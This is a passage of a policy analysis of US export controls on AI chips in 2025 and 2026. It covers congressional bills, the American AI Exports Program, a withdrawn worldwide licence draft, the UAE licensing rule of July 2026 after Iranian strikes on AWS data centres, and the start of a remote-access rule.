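American companies that wanted more chips had their own reason to oppose large foreign sales. The Senate Democrats warned that filling the Gulf orders would probably make American start-ups wait longer for chips. Senators Banks, a Republican, and Warren, a Democrat, responded to this concern with the GAIN AI Act.

The version in the Congressional Record (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips except to countries in groups A:4, A:5 and A:6. For countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and for "countries of concern", the exporter would also have had to certify that it had:

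- publicly offered the chips to American buyers on the same terms, for at least 15 business days;
- given preference to any American who wanted them;
- no backlog of American orders, and no reason to expect the export to cause one;
- offered foreign buyers no better price or terms than American ones.

BIS would have had to reject any application without this certificate. The bill also covered chips with modest processing power but fast memory, which would have included Nvidia's H20.

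The bill, which most coverage described as a restriction on sales to China, defined a country of concern to include any country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or planning to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed state. The Biden White House had suspected China of building such a facility in the UAE. If the Director had reached a similar conclusion under the bill, American companies would have had first claim on chips meant for G42, and the rule on backlogs would have blocked the sale completely while Nvidia's chips were sold out.

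Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, which protected their access to hardware. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Nvidia said that it would never deprive American customers and that the bill would restrict competition around the world, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. If Nvidia was right about its customers, certifying that it had no backlog should have been easy. Its stronger objection was to the delay, because a foreign buyer with a signed contract could lose its chips to an American buyer who came forward two weeks later.

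The White House also opposed the bill. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), David Sacks urged Senate Republicans in September 2025 to drop it, and officials worried that it would undermine their plan to spread American technology abroad. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate kept it anyway and passed the annual defence bill containing it by 77 votes to 20 in October. The House version of the defence bill did not include it, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December.

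According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, the administration built the core principles of his earlier bill into its January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Banks's next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply. The earlier bill gave the duty to certify to the chipmaker, while the new one would give it to a department that wants to promote exports. The new bill also drops the earlier bill's right of first refusal for American buyers.

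*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to join this year's defence bill. Five days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the defence bill includes it alongside the Chip Security Act. Banks presents it as a restriction on foreign adversaries, so it would probably do nothing for an American start-up waiting behind G42.

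## A worldwide licence drafted and withdrawn, early 2026

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration worked on two export policies that were hard to reconcile. One office of the Commerce Department recruited American companies to sell more AI abroad, while another drafted a rule that would have required nearly every foreign buyer of AI chips to get US permission. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026, eight days after the press reported it, and continued the sales programme.

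### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the sales programme through Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. One of the order's aims, quoted by CyberScoop, was to "secure our continued technological dominance". The Commerce Department launched the programme that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, and took proposals from April to June 2026.

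Companies apply in groups to sell a "full-stack" package, which contains everything a customer needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five layers:

- chips, servers, networking, storage and cloud services;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security for those models;
- applications for particular fields, such as health care, farming or defence.

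Each consortium must have a leader that is headquartered in the United States and has no foreign parent company. The biggest supplier in each layer must be a member. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot take part, even as subcontractors. Other foreign companies can. In exceptional cases, one may supply the models or most of the hardware, but only for its own country, so a French developer's model could go into a package for France but not into one for Morocco.

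At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States. Under Secretary William Kimmitt said the programme would "support high-value U.S. jobs", according to the International Trade Administration, and this condition is the most likely to do so. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a package built around them could fall short of 51 per cent, depending on what else the department counts as American. The department can still approve a package that falls short.

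Approved consortia go on a "menu" that American diplomats present to foreign buyers. They may also get faster reviews of their licence applications and, according to Kim (2026) in *US to Seek 'Full-Stack' AI Export Package Proposals From April 1*, priority access to federal credit. Approval does not guarantee a loan or a licence. A consortium that wants to sell 50,000 chips to a Saudi company still has to apply to BIS for a licence.

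The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that this was three times what officials had expected and that some worried about having enough staff. The department had hoped to decide on each complete application within 60 days, but it announced the first 33 consortia only on 16 November, 20 weeks after the deadline. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because official documents now use "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technology.

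*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the approved packages, which combines Salesforce's cloud software, its own and other companies' models, and AI agents for government work. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support with a single deal, without offering all five layers.

Critics disagreed about what the programme was for. *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program* (Omaar, 2025) urged the department to help companies export rather than act as a gatekeeper. The final terms largely meet that concern, since companies can still export without joining. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned against using the programme to endorse deals that companies would have made anyway. Salesforce illustrates this problem, because it says its technology already supports government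 work in more than 30 countries. The programme's best customers would be governments seriously considering a Chinese supplier, and the call for proposals favours markets where American diplomacy could change the buyer's choice.

### Conditions on chips for China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on selling AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the B200, at 36,000 TPP, does not.

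Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Shipments of a product to China also cannot exceed half of what its maker has shipped to US customers.

Other conditions concern how the chips are used. The Chinese buyer must check its customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, but the tests confirm only how powerful the chips are, not how they are used later. Maxwell Roberts of the think tank IAPS doubted that BIS could check later use, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

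BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. The law firm Pillsbury points out that a company's ownership alone can therefore rule out the easier review. A Chinese company now has a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Dubai, which is odd if the main worry is who uses them.

The administration was still negotiating over quantities in March. Officials had discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). By TPP, that limit would be about 60 per cent of what G42 was licensed to buy in November 2025. Under the January rule, the United States could allow chip sales even to its main rival if American customers came first and the buyer accepted enough conditions. The next draft applied a similar approach to the rest of the world.

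### The draft of March 2026

On 5 March Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring permission for "virtually all exports of AI accelerators", in the words of Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Reuters journalists Alper and Nellis saw a document with some of the terms. The requirements increased with the number of chips, counted in Nvidia's GB300s or their equivalent:

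- Up to about 1,000 chips, the buyer would get a simplified review. It might not need a licence if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster.
- Above that, the buyer would need the department's clearance before it could apply for a licence. It might also have to disclose details of its business and accept visits from US officials.
- Above 200,000 chips for one company in one country, the host government would have to negotiate with the United States over security and "matching" investment in American AI infrastructure.

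The exemption for small orders would have suited companies that wanted to run models rather than train large ones. A smuggler could still have split a big purchase into many small ones, so preventing this would have depended largely on how well sellers monitored their chips.

Alper and Nellis also reported that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments. If this applied to every order above 1,000, a hospital group buying 2,000 chips would have needed such assurances.

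Accounts of the top tier differ on what a foreign country would have to provide. Reuters reported that it would be investment or security guarantees. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says it would be both. Under the Reuters version, Britain could have promised strict security and invested nothing. Bloomberg's version is closer to what the UAE had accepted in 2025, and the Commerce Department said it was discussing "formalizing that approach". The draft set no ratio for the investment, so officials could have asked for more from one country than from another.

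### How it compared with the Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department said it would not return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* nevertheless described the new draft as much stricter than that rule. The draft was stricter for close allies, but potentially more generous to countries such as the UAE. The table converts the Diffusion Rule's limits into GB300s, at 54,000 TPP each.

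| | Diffusion Rule | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Allied companies building in allied countries | No individual licence | Licence for nearly all orders |
| Small orders elsewhere | About 500 chips a year without a licence | About 1,000 chips with light review |
| Largest cluster for one local company outside the allied group | About 94,000 chips in 2027, with advance approval | No fixed limit reported |
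| Foreign investment in the United States | Not required | Expected above 200,000 chips |
| Exports of model weights | Licence for the most advanced closed models | Not covered |

The British company Nscale planned to supply Microsoft with roughly 200,000 chips at four sites in the United States and Europe, according to TrendForce. The project was about the right size to test the difference between the two rules, but chips for the American sites would not have needed an export licence under either.

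If Nscale had put 50,000 chips at each site, the Diffusion Rule would have let it build in Britain or Norway without an individual licence. Poland was outside the allied group, and 50,000 GB300s there would have used more than three times the country's ordinary allocation. With advance approval as a data-centre operator, though, Nscale could have reached that number there by the end of 2026.

Under the March draft, Nscale would have needed the department's clearance and a licence at every European site, in Britain as well as Poland. It might also have had to obtain government assurances and admit American inspectors. The project would probably have stayed below the top tier, because the limit applied to each country separately and some of the 200,000 chips were going to the United States.

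That conclusion depends on whether the department counted chips by owner or by operator. TrendForce describes the limit as covering chips a single company owns, while Tom's Hardware refers to chips a single company operates. If the department had counted Microsoft as the operator, it could have added Nscale's chips to any others Microsoft was running in the same country.

The rules would have changed most for a larger version of the project, with more than 200,000 chips in Britain alone. The Diffusion Rule would have let Nscale build it without an individual licence, but under the draft the British government would have had to negotiate on Nscale's behalf. The cluster would need about 400 to 580 megawatts. At the cost Epoch AI estimated for the Stargate site in Shackelford County, matching that capacity in full would take $15 billion to $22 billion. Nscale might have been able to count its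 own American sites towards that, as G42 could probably have done with its data centres in Texas and New York.

For an Emirati company, by contrast, the draft was less restrictive than the Diffusion Rule. The rule's ceilings ruled out a cluster of 200,000 GB300s, while the draft would have made one possible if the UAE reached an agreement with the United States.

The draft's top tier replaced published limits with negotiation. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could reduce smuggling and make the largest clusters more secure. But he thought its worldwide reach suggested that officials wanted "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than security. That seems right, because a licence for 2,000 chips in Norway would do little to keep chips out of China but would give the United States something to bargain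 with.

### The withdrawal

The department withdrew the rule on Friday 13 March. A government website recorded that the review by other agencies had ended but gave no reason, according to *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* (Eastland, 2026). A US official told Freifeld of Reuters that the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft".

The work had gone further than this suggests. The department had sent the text to other agencies under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", and the White House's regulatory office had listed it for review on 26 February. Agencies usually reach that stage with a rule they hope to issue, although the review can still change or block it.

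The administration most likely withdrew the draft because it could not agree on it. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views on how to lead in AI while protecting national security. A White House official had already told Axios that the draft did not reflect "what President Trump has said on export controls", according to the Fudan article. The draft also fitted badly with the promise to spread American AI. It would have made buying from Nvidia slower and less certain in countries that had never needed a licence, just as the department was preparing to offer them full-stack packages.

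The Fudan article also mentions that Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 per cent and AMD's 2 per cent on the day of Bloomberg's report. Falls of that size are common for chip stocks, so they are weak evidence that investors forced the administration to retreat.

On 16 March, the next working day, the department invited companies to prepare their full-stack packages, while the older licence requirements stayed in place. "America's continued global leadership in AI depends on our ability to export", Kimmitt said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

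### Reactions abroad and the deal with Qatar

The scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the draft and the sales programme as two parts of one strategy. They thought the United States wanted to decide both who could buy computing power and which companies could supply it. They warned that European and South-East Asian countries trying to build their own AI would end up with data centres that were effectively American enclaves. A company such as Nscale would have to choose between revealing its customers to Washington and losing its supply of chips.

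Parts of this go beyond press reports. For example, the article suggests that buyers would have had to disclose the design of their models, which seems to be a guess based on earlier BIS procedures. It also comes from the country that American controls mainly target. But its central complaint, that the United States would use licences to extract concessions from friendly countries, is close to that of Khan, who had worked on national security for the Biden administration and had no reason to share a Chinese university's view.

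According to Just Security, the American move away from a rules-based export system is leading India to avoid relying too heavily on American technology. India did something similar when it built the Param supercomputer after having trouble buying Crays. Withdrawing the draft removed the threat of a worldwide licence but did not give India or anyone else a stable set of rules to plan around.

The administration kept making the kind of agreement that the draft would have required for the largest clusters. On 23 November 2026 it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can have 100,000, and data centres run by American companies can have the other 200,000. QAI's share is a third, compared with the fifth that G42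 was to receive under the draft agreement of 2025.

The terms include controls on physical and remote access and checks on customers. The department linked the deal to an economic partnership Trump agreed with Qatar in May 2025, which includes investment in the United States, but it published no matching ratio. It also set the limit as a number of chips, without naming a model or a maximum TPP. That could matter a great deal by 2028, since a B300 already has more than three times the TPP of an H100.

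## War in the Gulf and the United Arab Emirates rule of July 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and on 1 March Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE. The Gulf states had offered American companies a safe place to build quickly, and the war put both the safety and the speed in doubt. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed the Emirati government, G42 and eight American companies to receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence.

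### Strikes on Amazon's data centres

Drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments.

AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres kept apart so that one fire or power cut should not disable more than one group. The attack took two of the three Emirati zones offline at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. A customer who kept copies in two zones could have lost access to both. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

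Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it was targeting data centres that supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations, according to News On Air's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). The IRGC threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple on 31 March. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that Iran struck an Amazon Web Services site in Bahrain the next day, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire.

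The ceasefire that the United States and Iran agreed to on 17 June collapsed in July, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Later that month the IRGC claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's main infrastructure in Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's status page. *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found damage at two sites in satellite images, but that the images were too coarse to show how bad it was. Iran therefore probably hit the sites, but only the IRGC has said that they were destroyed.

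Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS had warned in March that recovery would be "prolonged". In September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update "in the coming months".

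These were ordinary cloud sites. A strike on a large AI cluster would probably cost more, because computing equipment makes up 70 to 80 per cent of the price of such a site, according to two estimates cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A drone that started a fire could ruin thousands of chips without destroying the building.

### The threat to the Abu Dhabi campus

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. It showed a map of the supposed site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

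Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. Four of them expected the 5-gigawatt project to become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus of 10 square miles. Officials were considering air defences, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. They might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north. The first gigawatt was expected to stay where it was, with some added protection.

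G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" but described the project's details as "subject to continuous review". Both statements can be true if the revisions affect only the later phases.

Spreading out the chips would make them harder to destroy but less useful for training large models. Inference would suffer much less, and the US Commerce Department had described it as a main purpose of the campus, pointing out how many people live within reach of Abu Dhabi. The critics who feared in 2025 that the UAE would host the world's most powerful training cluster may therefore have less to fear from the revised plan than from the original. American inspectors would, however, have more sites to visit.

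### Building costs in wartime

Just Security estimated in July that the war had probably erased the UAE's economic advantage. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Just Security assumed that the war would delay construction by six months, raise building costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10 per cent, and require war insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a site in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States.

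The figures come from the Carnegie model, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues published in June. They also modelled a longer war:

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in building costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of the investment | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of a UAE site compared with a US one | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

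With a US site worth about $10 billion, the Emirati advantage was about $350 million per site before the war. It became a disadvantage of about $170 million in the short war and $780 million in the long one.

Delay is the largest cost in most of the model's comparisons, but other costs also matter in a war. An 18-month delay alone would move the UAE from first to fourth among the ten countries studied. In the long-war scenario, the delay is only a year, but the UAE falls to sixth because insurance and construction also cost more.

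The insurance assumptions look low. After the fighting began, war cover in the Gulf reportedly cost $5 million for every $100 million insured, 19 times the earlier price. If that was a yearly price, a premium of 0.5 per cent of the investment would insure only a tenth of the site. Prices may have fallen since, but insuring the whole site in the spring of 2026 would have cost far more than even the long-war scenario assumes.

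The model also captures staffing problems only roughly. Just Security cited an estimate that about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI workers were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and more than 90 per cent in Israel. Foreign engineers can leave when missile attacks begin, and employers may have to pay them more to stay.

The UAE had little else to offset these costs. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimated that a 100-megawatt site would cost about the same in total to build and run in both countries, leaving out differences in grid connection time. If that is right, the UAE's main attraction was speed, which the war threatened most directly.

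But a company choosing a site also cares about revenue. In the Carnegie model, a 5 per cent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a site's value, which more than offsets the loss from the long war. A company with customers waiting but no powered building at home could still make money in Abu Dhabi. This may be why the Gulf states kept building during the war, as Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* found that investors expected Europe to gain business but the UAE to stay active, partly through sites abroad. G42 already had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as at home.

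### What the July rule changed

The rule took effect on 10 July 2026, and the Federal Register published it four days later. BIS did not publish a proposed rule or ask for comments first, because the law exempts export controls from both steps.

BIS removed the UAE from the country groups for chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missile technology (D:4), which made more licence exceptions available to exporters. For example, a company can now use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone controlled for missile reasons at an Emirati defence show. The controls on such items remain, so an exporter still needs either a licence or an exception that fits.

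BIS then added the UAE to A:5, the most favoured group, alongside longstanding NATO allies. Countries in A:5 can generally use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which covers some military items, satellites and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power. In the UAE, only the government and approved companies can use it. The UAE gained this status without joining any of the international export-control agreements, and BIS did not add it to groups A:1 to A:4, which list members of those agreements.

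Moving the UAE to Country Group A:5 would have ended its licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS does not enforce that requirement for countries in the group. BIS wrote a special provision to keep it for the UAE, so an exporter still needs a licence for chips in either performance tier unless the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
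|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Available |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Available |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Not available |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm | Licence, with favourable review | Not available |
| Everyone else | Licence | Not available |

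A private university or start-up in Dubai still needs a licence for advanced AI chips. Government contractors and state-owned corporations, such as the oil company ADNOC, also need one, because BIS limited the government's exemption to its own agencies. Accounts of the rule as a general end to chip licensing are therefore wrong. Just Security wrote that the Commerce Department had "lifted restrictions" on exporting these chips to the UAE, which is accurate for G42 but too broad for the country.

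In practice, the remaining requirement covers only a small part of the market. The listed companies include nearly all those known to be planning very large clusters in the UAE, and an unlisted company can rent computing power from them instead of importing chips. A single licence can cover 35,000 chips, so the number of applications is a poor measure of the rule's importance. BIS expected to receive only about 50 fewer applications a year for all types of goods, which would save exporters 25 hours of paperwork and $950.

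In 2023, BIS barred military buyers in the Gulf from using the exception for its weaker tier of chips. The July 2026 rule lets the Emirati Ministry of Defence receive the strongest tier without asking BIS for permission.

BIS also allows intermediaries. Only the final recipient and end users have to be on the list, so an unlisted dealer can buy chips for G42 and handle the shipment. Dealers are common in legitimate trade, but several of the smuggling cases described earlier allegedly depended on them. The exporter now has to judge whether the chips will reach G42, without BIS reviewing the sale in advance.

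### G42's deadline

The authorisations for G42 and Core42 last less than nine months. BIS wrote that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company owned mostly by American investors.

BIS did not define "US company". The term could mean a company that is incorporated in the United States, has its headquarters there or is mostly owned by Americans. G42 could meet the first test easily by incorporating in Delaware, but to meet the third, its owners would have to sell a large part of the business. Even then, Sheikh Tahnoun might keep control through special voting rights or his position as chairman. The Commerce Department should say which test it will use well before April, because a US address would provide little extra security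 if the same people still ran the company.

The text is also unclear about what happens if G42 meets the condition. A note to the list ends both authorisations automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Becoming a US company therefore does not seem to be enough by itself, and BIS would still have to give notice to keep G42 on the list.

If G42 became an American company, the US government would have more legal power over it, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government could seize a site or cut off its electricity.

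The deadline gives Washington some leverage over future shipments, but nothing in the rule would require G42 to return chips it had already received. G42 thus has a reason to import as many as it can before April. BIS set no limit, and Just Security wrote that G42 and similar companies could now buy "millions" of chips, but G42 would have nowhere to put that many. A million chips need 2 to 2.9 gigawatts, and the new Emirati data centres finished or nearly finished in December 2026 had a combined capacity of 0.3 gigawatts.

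### Thirty days for new applicants

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, which is normally a way to get the agency's reading of a rule. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS has five more days to tell the company and, if the answer is yes, begin adding it to the list.

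This is much faster than ordinary licensing, which can take 90 days before a case reaches the President. BIS also gave the Defense and Energy Departments, which can object to ordinary applications, no role in decisions about the list. In 2025, officials who disliked the Gulf agreements used the licensing process to slow them down, and the new procedure removes most of their opportunities to do so.

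BIS promised to consider each applicant's compliance record and national security interests, but it did not publish security standards like those for validated end users. A listed company receives at least as much freedom as a validated end user and, as far as the published text shows, has fewer duties.

BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. It gave no reason and singled out no other company in this way. A later official could abandon this position because it appears in BIS's explanation of the rule and not in the regulations themselves.

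It was also a poor choice politically. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, had already done business with World Liberty Financial, the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency company. MGX has legitimate reasons to want chips, since it invests heavily in AI infrastructure. But a public promise to favour a business partner of the President's family needed an explanation, and BIS could have judged MGX's applications on their merits without making that promise.

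### Official reasons and objections

BIS justified the rule mostly by the UAE's value as a military and commercial partner. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS also described the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued its direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Only 16 months earlier, the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, so the figure probably includes money it has not yet spent.

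On the risk of diversion, BIS wrote that the UAE had become a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and that an American export control officer was based there. These are reasonable points in the UAE's favour, but they do not explain why the evidence justified dropping licences for G42 in July 2026, eight months after officials had attached strict conditions to its chips. The main change in between was the war, in which the UAE had supported the United States.

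Critics writing in Just Security argued that Washington had given up one of its most valuable sources of influence and received little in return. They found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. They expected the United States to know less about who was using the chips and to be less able to protect model weights from theft. They also objected that the rule would encourage companies to put critical infrastructure within range of Iranian missiles.

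A defender of the July rule could answer that the UAE had already given something in return for the chips. The Straits Times reports that in 2025 the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in exchange for access to chips. BIS presented the July rule as consistent with that agreement. Emirati leaders had also grown frustrated with slow deliveries, and a partner that keeps its side of a bargain for a year without getting most of the chips may reasonably look for another supplier.

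This answer would be more convincing if the 2025 promises were public and enforceable. The published agreement does not mention China, and the Commerce Department's best way to enforce the promises had been to withhold licences, as it did in 2025. It lost that option in July for companies on the list. BIS wrote that the new access would not compromise the building of digital infrastructure in the United States, but it included no investment ratio or other mechanism to ensure this.

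The critics overstate their case when they say the United States has lost control over computing power. BIS can remove companies from the list, G42's authorisation expires in April, and other restrictions in Part 744 of the EAR still apply, including those that BIS added in November for remote Chinese customers. But the United States has made its legal powers much harder to use, because removing a company takes a public decision against a wartime partner, whereas an official can delay a licence simply by not acting on it.

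A better rule would have listed the eight American companies and left G42 under licensing until it had become a US company. G42 would then have had a stronger reason to finish the change, and the government could have kept its security conditions in the meantime. Under the 2025 draft, the American companies were to receive four fifths of the chips, so most of the campus could still have gone ahead.

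### Deliveries and construction in the UAE

Only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 before the July rule, and Just Security could not say how many chips it contained. Public sources do not show how many G42 received afterwards, though more is known about the buildings.

On 8 December 2026 Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). The site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before regular use. Khazna was also preparing to hand over a 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026; MEED, *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres*, 2026).

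The two campus buildings could hold roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips, which fits the partners' original plan for about 100,000. Their power capacity is a fifth of Stargate UAE's and 4 per cent of the 5 gigawatts announced in 2025. The buildings are finished, but they may not yet contain a working cluster, and the announcement did not include the number of chips installed.

Still, the project was not far behind schedule. Khazna finished the first buildings less than 19 months after Trump attended the project's unveiling in May 2025, and more than nine of those months were in wartime. If the buildings start operating by March 2027, the project will have taken about as long as the pre-war average of 22 months. Just Security's estimate of a six-month delay looks too pessimistic for this site, but the site had the full support of the Emirati state. A private developer that had to compete for workers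 and shipping might have done worse.

### Saudi Arabia and Israel

HUMAIN received at least some of its Nvidia Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services were reportedly using them by July 2026. In August 2026, it was also running AMD chips for customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that AWS was still preparing its Saudi cloud region and planned to launch it by the end of the year.

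Most of HUMAIN's larger projects were still plans. In October it announced up to 84 megawatts of further capacity with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) put this at about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027. The whole expansion would provide little more than 1 per cent of HUMAIN's long-term target of 6.6 gigawatts. HUMAIN also signed up the cloud company Nebius as the first customer for a campus at Neom, the planned city on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

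HUMAIN's borrowing shows its priorities better than its targets do. In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). About $293 million was for chips using 25 megawatts, and $373 million was for power lines and substations that could serve a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Saudi Arabia was preparing to connect 40 times as much computing as the loan would buy. This makes sense if power takes longer to arrange than chips, but it also lets HUMAIN see whether customers come before it buys more chips.

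Neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel had received terms like the UAE's when Just Security published its analysis in late July. The analysis expected both to ask for them and doubted that Washington could keep favouring the UAE. Saudi Arabia has the clearer complaint, because HUMAIN got the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025 but after July still needed a licence for each new batch, while G42 did not.

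Israel's position on AI chips was already better than Saudi Arabia's. Israel is in D:4, but it is also in A:6, and BIS does not enforce the chip requirement for A:6 countries. Israel was not in A:5, whose members have wider access to military and other sensitive goods.

The November 2026 agreement with Qatar suggests that the Emirati terms had not become the regional standard. That agreement capped the number of chips, whereas the July rule set no limit on what its listed recipients could import into the UAE.

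## The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent computing time on them from data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia or Singapore. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule against this. Suppliers now need a licence for chips going to any overseas data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. The rule also extended chip licensing to five more countries and repealed the Diffusion Rule.

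### Why renting was legal

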